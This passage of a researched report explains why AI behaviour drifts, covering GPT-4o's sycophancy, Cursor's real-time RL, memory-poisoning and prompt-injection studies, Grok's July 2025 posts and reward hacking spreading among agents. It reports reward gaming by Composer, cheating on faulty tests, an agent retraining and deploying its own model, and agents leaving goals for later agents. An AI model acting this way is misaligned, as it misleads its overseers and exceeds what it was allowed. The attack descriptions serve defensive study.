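Programmers who build on these models can usually choose a fixed version. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots that lock in one version of the model. Google recommends its "stable" models for most finished products and says they "usually don't change". Its "latest" label moves to a new model at every release, with two weeks' notice by email.

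A model's name is not always a reliable guide to whether the model is fixed. Anthropic warns that many people mistake undated names such as claude-sonnet-4-6 for pointers to the newest version, when each refers to one fixed model. But the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 is a pointer. Anthropic says that if a fixed model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to the surrounding infrastructure.

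A fixed model's output can also get worse because of the product built around it. The bug in old sessions was one of three changes that affected Claude Code in spring 2026. In early March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. In April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions, which made its code worse in combination with other changes to the instructions. Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's developer interface had none of these problems.

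The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the reported problems at first. The company later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It then withdrew the word limit.

### Damage and repair

The cause of the drift determines who is affected and what the developer has to repair:

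| | Input-driven drift | Update-driven drift | Change around the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the bad replies? | Mainly people who send the new inputs | Possibly any user, or anyone who uses a trigger | Users of the affected product or feature |
| Does the damage last once the attackers leave? | No, but the jailbreak still works if someone tries it again | Yes, until the developer replaces the weights | Yes, until the developer reverses the change; there may be no attacker |
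| Does restoring the old weights help? | Not if the old weights have the same weakness | Yes, if the checkpoint predates the fault | No |
| Do earlier test results still describe the model? | Yes, but they may not cover the new inputs | No, the developer has to repeat the tests | Yes for the model alone, but not for the whole product |
| What must the developer repair? | Filters, account controls and the next model's training | The weights, and the training data or method behind the fault | The instruction, setting or software |

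### What outsiders can check

People outside the company can run some of these tests on a closed commercial service:

| Test | What an outsider can do | What only the developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Replay fixed prompts | Compare versions that are still available | Withdrawn checkpoints |
| Open a fresh session | Run the whole test | Nothing |
| Compare fingerprints | Look for changes in the replies | The weight files, and records of which servers used them |
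| Restore an earlier version | Switch their own requests to an older version, if the company still offers it | The ability to switch everyone |
| Divide a rise between weights and traffic | Do it for their own prompts | A record of what everyone else sent |

Outsiders have to save a model's replies while that version is available, because companies retire old models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates for its models. In June 2026, the company gave developers six months' notice that it would remove three image models. Users who keep good logs can detect changes in behaviour. InfoQ (2026) describes how Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had begun to edit code before researching the problem. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms match closely.

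Researchers have also found cheap ways to detect that a model has changed. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities vary between requests, the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices.

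Most services don't reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got round this by looking for prompts on which two tokens tie for first place. If a small change to the weights moves one token's score ahead by δ, its share of the replies at temperature T becomes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

With δ = 0.05 and the normal temperature of 1, the split moves only from 50–50 to about 51–49, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it moves to 99–1, which a few replies are enough to reveal. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the provider had redirected requests to an entirely different model. The method relies on a very low temperature, so it would not work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, where users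 cannot set the temperature.

Neither method can distinguish new weights from new software or instructions. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes; two did not reply and two declined to give details. If the weights are public, an outsider can run an authentic copy and compare its replies with those of the service, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Outsiders have no such copy of a closed model. Cryptographic methods can prove which weights produced a reply, but they require the provider's cooperation, and one takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

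Even proof that the weights had changed would not show that users caused the change. An investigator would need the training data, with a record of where each example came from and when. Developers may also have trouble getting the evidence they need. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it took so long to understand that summer's bugs because its privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

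## Which AI systems now train on what users do?

Some developers openly train on their users' behaviour. Few of them update a model after every message, as many people believe Microsoft did with Tay. Most retrain periodically, which takes anywhere from five hours to many months. Frozen weights and online learning are therefore two ends of a range, and a system's place on it depends on how quickly users' behaviour affects the weights and what checks the new weights must pass before deployment.

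### Permission and delay

Anthropic asks consumers whether it may train on their conversations with Claude. Under its *Data policies* as of autumn 2025, new users choose at sign-up, existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and anyone can change the setting later. Permission covers new chats and coding sessions, and old ones that the user resumes. Anthropic does not train generative models on the code and prompts that business customers send to Claude Code unless they choose to provide the data for that purpose.

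When a user of the programming tool Cursor turns off Privacy Mode, the company may train its models on the user's code, prompts and "editor actions", according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Editor actions matter because Cursor can learn from what programmers do with a suggestion as well as from what they write.

People who use these settings to opt out still get a model that other people's conversations have helped to shape. If the developer keeps the current model frozen, as Anthropic promises to do for each Claude model name, conversations from people who opt in can affect only later models.

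The delay then depends on how often the developer releases new weights. Meta took from 2022 to 2023 to turn conversations with BlenderBot 3 into a new version. OpenAI was faster with GPT-4o. It made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and one of them went badly wrong.

### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI rolled out the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

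A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains these updates. OpenAI starts with a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on good replies written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

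The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A hypothetical example shows how this could change what a model learns. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the training system gives each possible reply a main score, m, and a score for how much users would like it, t. If user feedback makes up a share u of the total, then

$$R=(1-u)\,m+u\,t$$

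| | Main score | User score | Total if u = 0.2 | Total if u = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the frank reply while user feedback makes up less than a third of the total. Above a third, it favours the flattering one, even though the replies and their scores stay the same.

OpenAI believes something like this happened. The update also included changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In the example, two changes that each moved a fifth of the score towards pleasing the user would pass separately but favour flattery when combined. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much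 each change contributed, so the thumbs data may not have been the main cause.

In its first account, it also blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback. This is a natural weakness of a thumbs-up button, since people usually press it before they know whether the advice was good.

The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. But OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two replies people prefer, and by how much they use the product. These measures are close to what the new signal rewarded in training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people could be expected to do well on them.

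OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI relied on the good results from users instead, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the instructions the model reads before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for up to five days.

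In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, a malicious user gave a thumbs up to false statements, but ChatGPT's users could push GPT-4o towards flattery without malice, by approving of replies they liked. OpenAI's mistake was in how it used their ratings. A filter that removed trolls would have left those ratings in, because they were an accurate record of what people enjoyed reading.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release. It also promised to block a release if testers raised serious concerns about the model's behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good. This last change would probably have made the most difference in April, because only the testers had noticed anything wrong before release.

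### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor shortened the loop much further in March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains Composer, its programming model, on the reactions of people using it for work. Cursor first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete feature.

Each cycle begins with the current checkpoint of Composer in public use. Cursor's software records how programmers respond to it and turns those responses into rewards. After collecting billions of tokens from these interactions, the company calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This is still periodic retraining, but someone who uses Composer in the morning and evening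 may be using two different versions.

Cursor wants a short cycle partly because reinforcement learning works best when the model being trained is the one that produced the data. If the data comes from an older version, the rewards may apply to behaviour that the current model no longer shows. Jackson and colleagues say that old data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

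They also want real users because users are hard to simulate. Most coding models learn in simulated programming environments, and so did Composer 2, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Developers can simulate a computer quite accurately, but they find it much harder to simulate a person who gives vague instructions, changes their mind and deletes code they dislike.

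Cursor A/B tested the resulting model against an ordinary version of Composer 1.5. Users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for replies. These are probably relative changes, so users who had kept 80% of edits would now keep about 82%. The gains are small but useful to a company with so many users. As with GPT-4o, though, an A/B test based on users' reactions is a weak check on a model trained to get good reactions. Code has to run, so a programmer may discover a bad answer sooner than someone given bad personal advice.

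Composer also learned to game its rewards in two ways. One involved tool calls, which are commands to do things like read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

Composer probably learned to make broken calls, even though Cursor had discarded those examples, because training made the alternatives less common. Suppose that on a task far beyond its abilities, Composer makes a valid attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. The valid attempts fail, so training lowers their probability, while nothing lowers the probability of a broken call. Once valid attempts become ten times less likely relative to broken calls, broken calls make up 17% of the total. After another tenfold drop, they make up 67%. Cursor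 fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and penalising them.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward in a way that was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing, and it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Programmers often want such questions, but the reward gave the model no incentive to stop asking and write the code. Without a correction, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

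Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of gaming harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while a real programmer who doesn't get working code will complain. That is true only if the complaint affects the reward. The broken calls went unpenalized because Cursor had discarded the evidence, and the company discovered the excessive questions through its own monitoring. Users also may not complain, since many GPT-4o users liked the behaviour that OpenAI later removed.

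Composer's safeguards can be compared with those of GPT-4o and with the little that Microsoft disclosed about Tay:

| | Tay, March 2016 | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Composer, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did users' behaviour affect the weights? | Unknown | Yes, through ratings | Yes, through reactions to its work |
| Time between versions | Unknown, if there was more than one that day | About ten weeks | As little as five hours |
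| Checks before release | Filtering and stress tests before launch | Automated tests, expert testers and a small public trial | Automated tests on every checkpoint |
| Response to the failure | Offline after about 16 hours | Previous weights restored within five days | Rewards corrected |

Cursor tests every checkpoint, whereas Microsoft has never described any test that Tay's new weights had to pass, if Tay did learn during the day. One of Cursor's tests, CursorBench, draws its tasks from the work of the company's own engineers. A task typically has a short, vague request and a solution that changes 181 lines of code. These tasks are much closer to real programming than those in most public tests, and because they are not public, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

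But five hours leaves little time for people to try out a new version, and expert testers were the ones who noticed something wrong with GPT-4o. Frequent retraining can also compound a mistake. OpenAI took about three days to recognise its problem, but it trained no new version on users' reactions to the flattery in that time. In three days, Cursor could train 14 Composer checkpoints, each on reactions to the one before. But it can also release a correction in five hours.

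Jackson and colleagues discuss how a model might exploit the rewards, but not how a hostile user might. Such a user could ask for code with a security flaw and keep it in an unused project, which could reward the model for writing it. *LLM Hypnosis* showed that malicious ratings could teach a small model to write insecure code. An attacker's data would be a tiny part of the billions of tokens in each Composer cycle, although for some attacks the number of bad examples matters more than their share. Nobody has shown that this attack would work on Composer, and a test like CursorBench might not reveal it.

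It is unclear whether the training loop still runs. *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's developer on 14 August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November. The announcement described a faster, rewritten program but did not mention how Composer learns. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, writes that the product keeps its agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, but the harness could stay the same whether or not the weights change every five hours.

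Cursor kept its permission to train on users' data after the sale. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, recorded the relevant clause on 9 September. In July, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported that SpaceX's AI unit had already trained the model with Cursor, so SpaceX also has an obvious interest in the method. These facts make it plausible that the loop has continued, but they are not direct evidence.

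### An agent that retrained its own model

OpenAI and Cursor both decided to train on users' reactions. An experiment by the AI security company Irregular suggests that weights may also change without such a decision. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published on 16 September 2026, studied a company-style system that used one open-weight model for two jobs. One copy ran an application that translated ordinary English into commands in kelp, a made-up database language. Another copy maintained the application as a coding agent.

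The application could not write kelp and scored 0% on the test questions. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly, without mentioning training. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had training software, the model's weights and a way to deploy a new model. It concluded that the model was the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. Because the agent ran on the same weights as the application, it had also changed the model that would run future copies of itself.

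In further experiments, Irregular showed that a model retrained by an agent could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the original source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned. Every application and agent that used the shared model inherited these changes.

The researchers had given the agent everything it needed, and retraining was a sensible way to teach a model a language it had never seen. So the experiment is good evidence that an agent can retrain a model without being told to, but not that this often happens in real companies. Agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to the tools and weights, and less often when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the update.

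Here the users' complaints started the process, but the agent chose the training data. Someone who found that the company had no policy of training on user data might wrongly conclude that users could not affect the weights. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may change a model at all, and separately evaluating and approving the result. A company could also deny the agent permission to overwrite the weights, and the agent could still repair most ordinary software.

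### Would one model per user limit the damage?

When everyone shares a model, one person's influence on the weights can affect everyone else. Separate models would seem to prevent this. Engram, which launched in June 2026, is building something close to separate models, and Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

Engram trains a model on a customer's documents and on its employees' conversations with AI agents. Venture Capital Access Online's *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually Knows Your Organization* (2026) describes tests with Microsoft, the note-taking service Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. A model that has already learned how a company works doesn't have to reread the same files for every question, which Engram says can cut the number of tokens used by up to a factor of 100.

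Two of Engram's co-founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, explain the method in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. They mostly train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a larger model. In LoRA, one common kind, training leaves a large table of weights W alone and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, they contain about 65,000 weights in total, or 0.4% as many. A provider can therefore keep one large model and store a separate adapter for each customer. The system can then keep learning through the adapters while the large model's weights stay frozen. Comparing only the hashes of the large model would not reveal a change to a customer's adapter.

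Engram describes its models as "always training", and Lin hopes everybody will eventually have their own. For now, the company trains one model per team, because teams have collected more material and organised it better than individuals have. One colleague can therefore still affect the model the others use.

Suppose a service has a million users in teams of ten. If they all share one model, a hostile user who corrupts it affects a million people. If each team has its own model, the same user affects only ten, but the attack is probably easier because that user supplies about a tenth of the training data instead of a millionth. A team's model that trains on a private document, as in Irregular's experiment, might also repeat the contents to a colleague who was never allowed to read it.

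Giving each person a separate model removes most of the risk from colleagues, as long as the provider doesn't later pool the data to train a common model. Outsiders are still a risk, because a model that trains on everything in someone's files will also train on a contract or report that a stranger sent them, and an attacker could send the same document to thousands of people. Filtering might help, but Biderman prefers to filter as little as possible. He says people see a lot of rubbish on TikTok without going "completely off the rails", and he thinks models should be able to do the same. The poisoning experiments give little reason to expect this of current models.

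A personal model also gives its user more power over it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding model that gradually stops refusing requests because users keep objecting to its refusals, often for legitimate reasons. A shared model would also learn from everyone else's behaviour, which could limit the effect of one determined criminal's objections. A personal model would learn only from the criminal, who could gradually train it to help with an attack. Other users' models would not pick up the change, but the attack could still harm other people.

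## What can users change when the weights stay frozen?

Users can also influence an AI product without anybody training a model, because they and sometimes strangers write much of its context:

| Part of the context | Who can write to it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The developer | Until the developer edits them |
| Current conversation | The user | Usually one session |
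| Documents and web pages | Anyone who can publish them or send them to the user | As long as the assistant can find them |
| Live posts on a social network | Any user of the network | As long as the posts stay up |
| Persistent memory | The user, and the assistant when it takes notes | Until someone deletes it |
| Messages from other agents | Those agents, and anyone who can influence them | As long as the shared record exists |

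Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe such a product as a loop of reading and writing. Slightly simplified, and with the weights θ added, their model is

$$z_t=R(S_t,x_t)\qquad y_t=f(x_t,z_t;\theta)\qquad S_{t+1}=W(S_t,x_t,y_t)$$

Here S_t is everything the product has saved by time t. When a user sends the request x_t, the product looks up saved material z_t that seems relevant, and the model writes the reply y_t. The product then saves something from the exchange, which gives the new state S_{t+1}. The weights have no time subscript because they never change. The same request can still get a different answer next week, because the product may have saved new material by then.

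### How one hostile input becomes a lasting note

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a marketing page, and the page contains text designed to make the assistant remember that this user prefers a certain brand of drink. The assistant, or a separate note-taking program, saves the preference as if the user had stated it. When the session ends, the page disappears from the context, but the note stays in a file or database. Weeks later the user asks for help with a shopping list. The memory system finds the note and puts it into the new context, and the model recommends the brand, which looks to the user like ordinary personalisation.

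The attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{saved})\times P(\text{recalled}\mid\text{saved})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{recalled})$$

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step for six models. These are their results for planted preferences and beliefs, when the later request was on a related subject:

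| Model | Saved the false note | Recalled it later | Used it once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

The three rates multiply to about 39% for GPT-5.4 and about 78% for DeepSeek. In tests of the whole chain, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Notes meant to make an agent take an action succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases. Claude did best here, mainly because it saved only 6.5% of such notes. When the later request was unrelated to the note, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

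These rates are for attack text that the researchers refined with an automated search. A cruder attack, which hid the false memory in a made-up user review, worked on the two GPT models less than 5% of the time and never on Claude. But Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek still saved between 62% and 79% of the false preferences.

The researchers also tested previously successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. In 25 attempts on each, ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. So the problem exists in real products, but testing only proven attacks can't show how often a new one would work.

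Better instructions helped some models a great deal. With one carefully optimised warning, Kimi saved 6% of false preferences, down from 95%. When the researchers let the attack adapt to the warning, the share rose to 65%.

### After the attacker leaves

A planted note can keep affecting a model's behavior for as long as it exists. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as personal assistants with two kinds of saved state, a memory file and a list of scheduled tasks. The software adds the memory file to the model's instructions at the start of every session. By default, it also runs the assistant every 30 minutes to carry out the scheduled tasks, whether or not the user is there, so a hostile task could run 48 times a day.

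GPT-5.4 added the hostile task to its schedule in only one of 30 attempts, while Qwen3-235B did so in 28. Once the task was scheduled, the models usually carried it out. Qwen did what the attacker wanted in 77% of all trials in the first follow-up session and 70% in the fifth. Across the models, there was no steady decline. Each session began with the same file, so the model had no new reason to ignore it in later sessions.

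They also told three of the models that they could inspect and edit their saved notes and should challenge suspicious ones. None deleted or corrected any entries. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, similarly found that most agents rarely examined their memory as carefully as new material from outside, although Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant than the rest.

How the memory works matters as much as which model reads it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted one hostile text in an agent's first session and followed it through later tasks in five memory systems. With text tailored to each system, and GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, they got these results:

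| Memory system | Saved at least part of the text | Later tasks in which it was recalled | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% |

Graphiti always saved the text but usually didn't retrieve it, because it returns short facts about relationships instead of whole records. A long history also gives the user some protection, since more notes compete for space in the context. In a harder test that mixed several kinds of work, Letta's agent followed the attacker in about 15% of later tasks, but that fell to zero when the researchers first filled its memory with some 50 harmless conversations. In the long-history test, the attacker succeeded in only 5% of Memora's tasks, but at least once in 45% of its runs.

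Agents can save reusable skills, which are procedures for later tasks, as well as facts. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compares attacks through the conversation, memory and skills, and reports that skills were the most vulnerable overall.

### Private and shared memory

A user's private notes normally affect only that user's sessions, but *SMSR* (2026) points out that in a shared memory, one user's messages can affect everyone's replies. This is close to what most people think happened with Tay, but it requires no training.

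Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can plant malicious records in an agent's shared memory. The attacker could only send messages and read the replies. The targets were agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In the medical case, the attacker tried to make a question about one patient return another patient's data. The malicious records entered the shared memory in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that these tests mostly used idealised conditions, so the rates in a busy real system may well be lower.

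Shared memory can cause errors even when every user means well. In an example from *No Attacker Needed*, a user asks a medical database agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. A colleague who means the calendar year then asks the same question and gets two patients instead of none, with no hint that anything is wrong. In tests with GPT-4o, such harmless notes changed 57% to 71% of other users' results. The researchers had chosen notes and tasks that were likely to clash, so the share in everyday use should be much smaller.

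They also tried rewriting each exchange before saving it, to remove anything that applied only to one user. This cut the problem from 57% to 6% when the users shared a chat history. For one of the medical databases, it only fell from 71% to 33%, partly because that agent also saved code, and one user's assumptions could survive in the code. Giving each user a separate memory would avoid the problem, but colleagues would then no longer benefit from each other's sessions.

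### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People on the social network X can get a public reply from it by typing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

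xAI later published a detailed explanation, which a Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some code that runs before the language model. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's context. Staff noticed the offensive replies the next morning and experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging.

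According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put earlier posts in a thread ahead of its own values. If users had already written hate speech there, Grok tended to reinforce it when it should have refused. Users could write part of Grok's context through their posts, and xAI's instructions gave that part more influence over its replies. xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the old instructions, reran the problem threads to check that the replies were now acceptable, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

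xAI says that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and affected no other service using a Grok model. If those services ran on the same weights, this is strong evidence that new weights did not cause the fault. But this is xAI's own account, and the company had first described its response differently. In a statement on 8 July, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), it thanked users for helping it to "identify and update the model", though "the model" may just have been a loose way to refer to the whole bot.

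The old instructions may not explain everything either. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI did not mention this change in its explanation, so the public can't tell how much it contributed. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably played a part too. That is plausible, because none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The antisemitic material must have come from the posts in the context or from what the model had learned before release, and an instruction can bring out either without changing the weights.

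The episode outwardly resembled Tay's. Both bots praised Hitler on a social network and went offline after about 16 hours, and hostile users' posts partly shaped what both bots wrote. Users could dictate a tweet to Tay with a command, and they could set the tone of a thread that Grok then joined. But xAI, unlike Microsoft, explained the mechanism, and it did not report retraining as either the cause or the remedy.

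### How cheating spreads among agents

Other agents can also supply hostile or misleading context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. The agents used six commercial models, but about 80% of them used GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that detects the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Only 7% of Luna agents cheated when they worked alone.

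Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence telling the agents that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

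When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test, so some agents may have copied the method because it was useful, regardless of whether the team approved of it.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, even though the record in these networks did not mark any cheat as accepted. The spread of cheating depended heavily on the task, since all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rules.

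Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so cheating does not inevitably spread.

Vaid used released models with fixed weights, so none of this changed the weights. A further experiment shows that the influence was mostly in the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. If the first problem had altered the weights, starting a new conversation would not have removed most of the effect.

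Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that found a message board and used exploits other agents had suggested there. The foundation notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages changed their behaviour.

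### A frozen model in a changing product

Notes, instructions and teammates' messages all reach the model as context, so the drift in these cases is input-driven. It can look update-driven from the outside, because a saved note keeps influencing the model after its author leaves and can affect people who have done nothing unusual.

This can mislead an investigator who logs only what users type. If users type exactly the same messages in June as in March, and the weight files from both months have the same hash, neither the inputs nor the weights will seem to have changed. Yet the product may fail far more often in June because its memory has filled up with bad notes. A log of complete contexts would show the difference.

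It is more accurate to say what is frozen. A model is frozen if its weights stay the same. A product is frozen only if its instructions, software and saved state stay the same too, and hardly any assistant with a memory meets that standard. The place where the influence is stored also determines what the operator has to repair:

| Case | What changed | Who may be affected later | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
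| Jailbreak in one session | The conversation | Nobody, if the product saves nothing | Start a new session |
| False note in private memory | One user's saved notes | That user | Delete the note and any copies |
| False note in shared memory | Everyone's saved notes | Anyone who uses that memory | Restore the memory from before the attack |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions, and posts in the thread | Anyone who got a reply | Delete the instructions |
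| Cheating in a team of agents | The shared record | Agents that read the record | Remove the cheat from the record |
| Poisoned training data | The weights | Any user of the model | Restore an earlier checkpoint |

### Clearing or restoring the state

If a problem disappears in a fresh session without the saved notes, an engineer can find the bad note by restoring the notes in groups until the problem returns.

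Deleting the original note may not be enough, because an agent that follows it may save a record of what it did, and that record can carry the same instruction. In *MemoryDojo*, about 63% of the later tasks in which A-MEM recalled the tailored attack text involved at least one such copy. To find every copy, the operator needs to know which session wrote each note and which older notes the agent had read in that session. Without these records, it is safer to restore a backup from before the attack, but this also erases everything useful saved since then. If an assistant saves 40 notes a week and the attack happened three weeks ago, restoring the backup removes about 120 notes, only a few of which carry the instruction.

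Adding a correction to a shared record has a limited effect. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Removing the cheat from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test this.

Replacing the model does not clear the saved state either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can leave goals in saved state for a later agent to pursue, even one that runs on a different model. Some agents did this through shared files after researchers had disabled their memory. If an operator upgrades to new weights but keeps the old notes, the new model may still pursue the old goals.

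The operator also can't control some of the state. A week after the antisemitic posts, xAI reported that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when people asked for its surname, since it didn't have one. Willison quotes the company as saying the searches picked up the viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Although xAI could delete its own faulty instructions, it could not delete the meme from the internet, so it changed Grok 4's instructions.

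## Does freezing the weights make earlier tests trustworthy?

Suppose a developer freezes a whole product, not just its weights. Whether earlier tests still describe it depends on an argument with a gap near the end:

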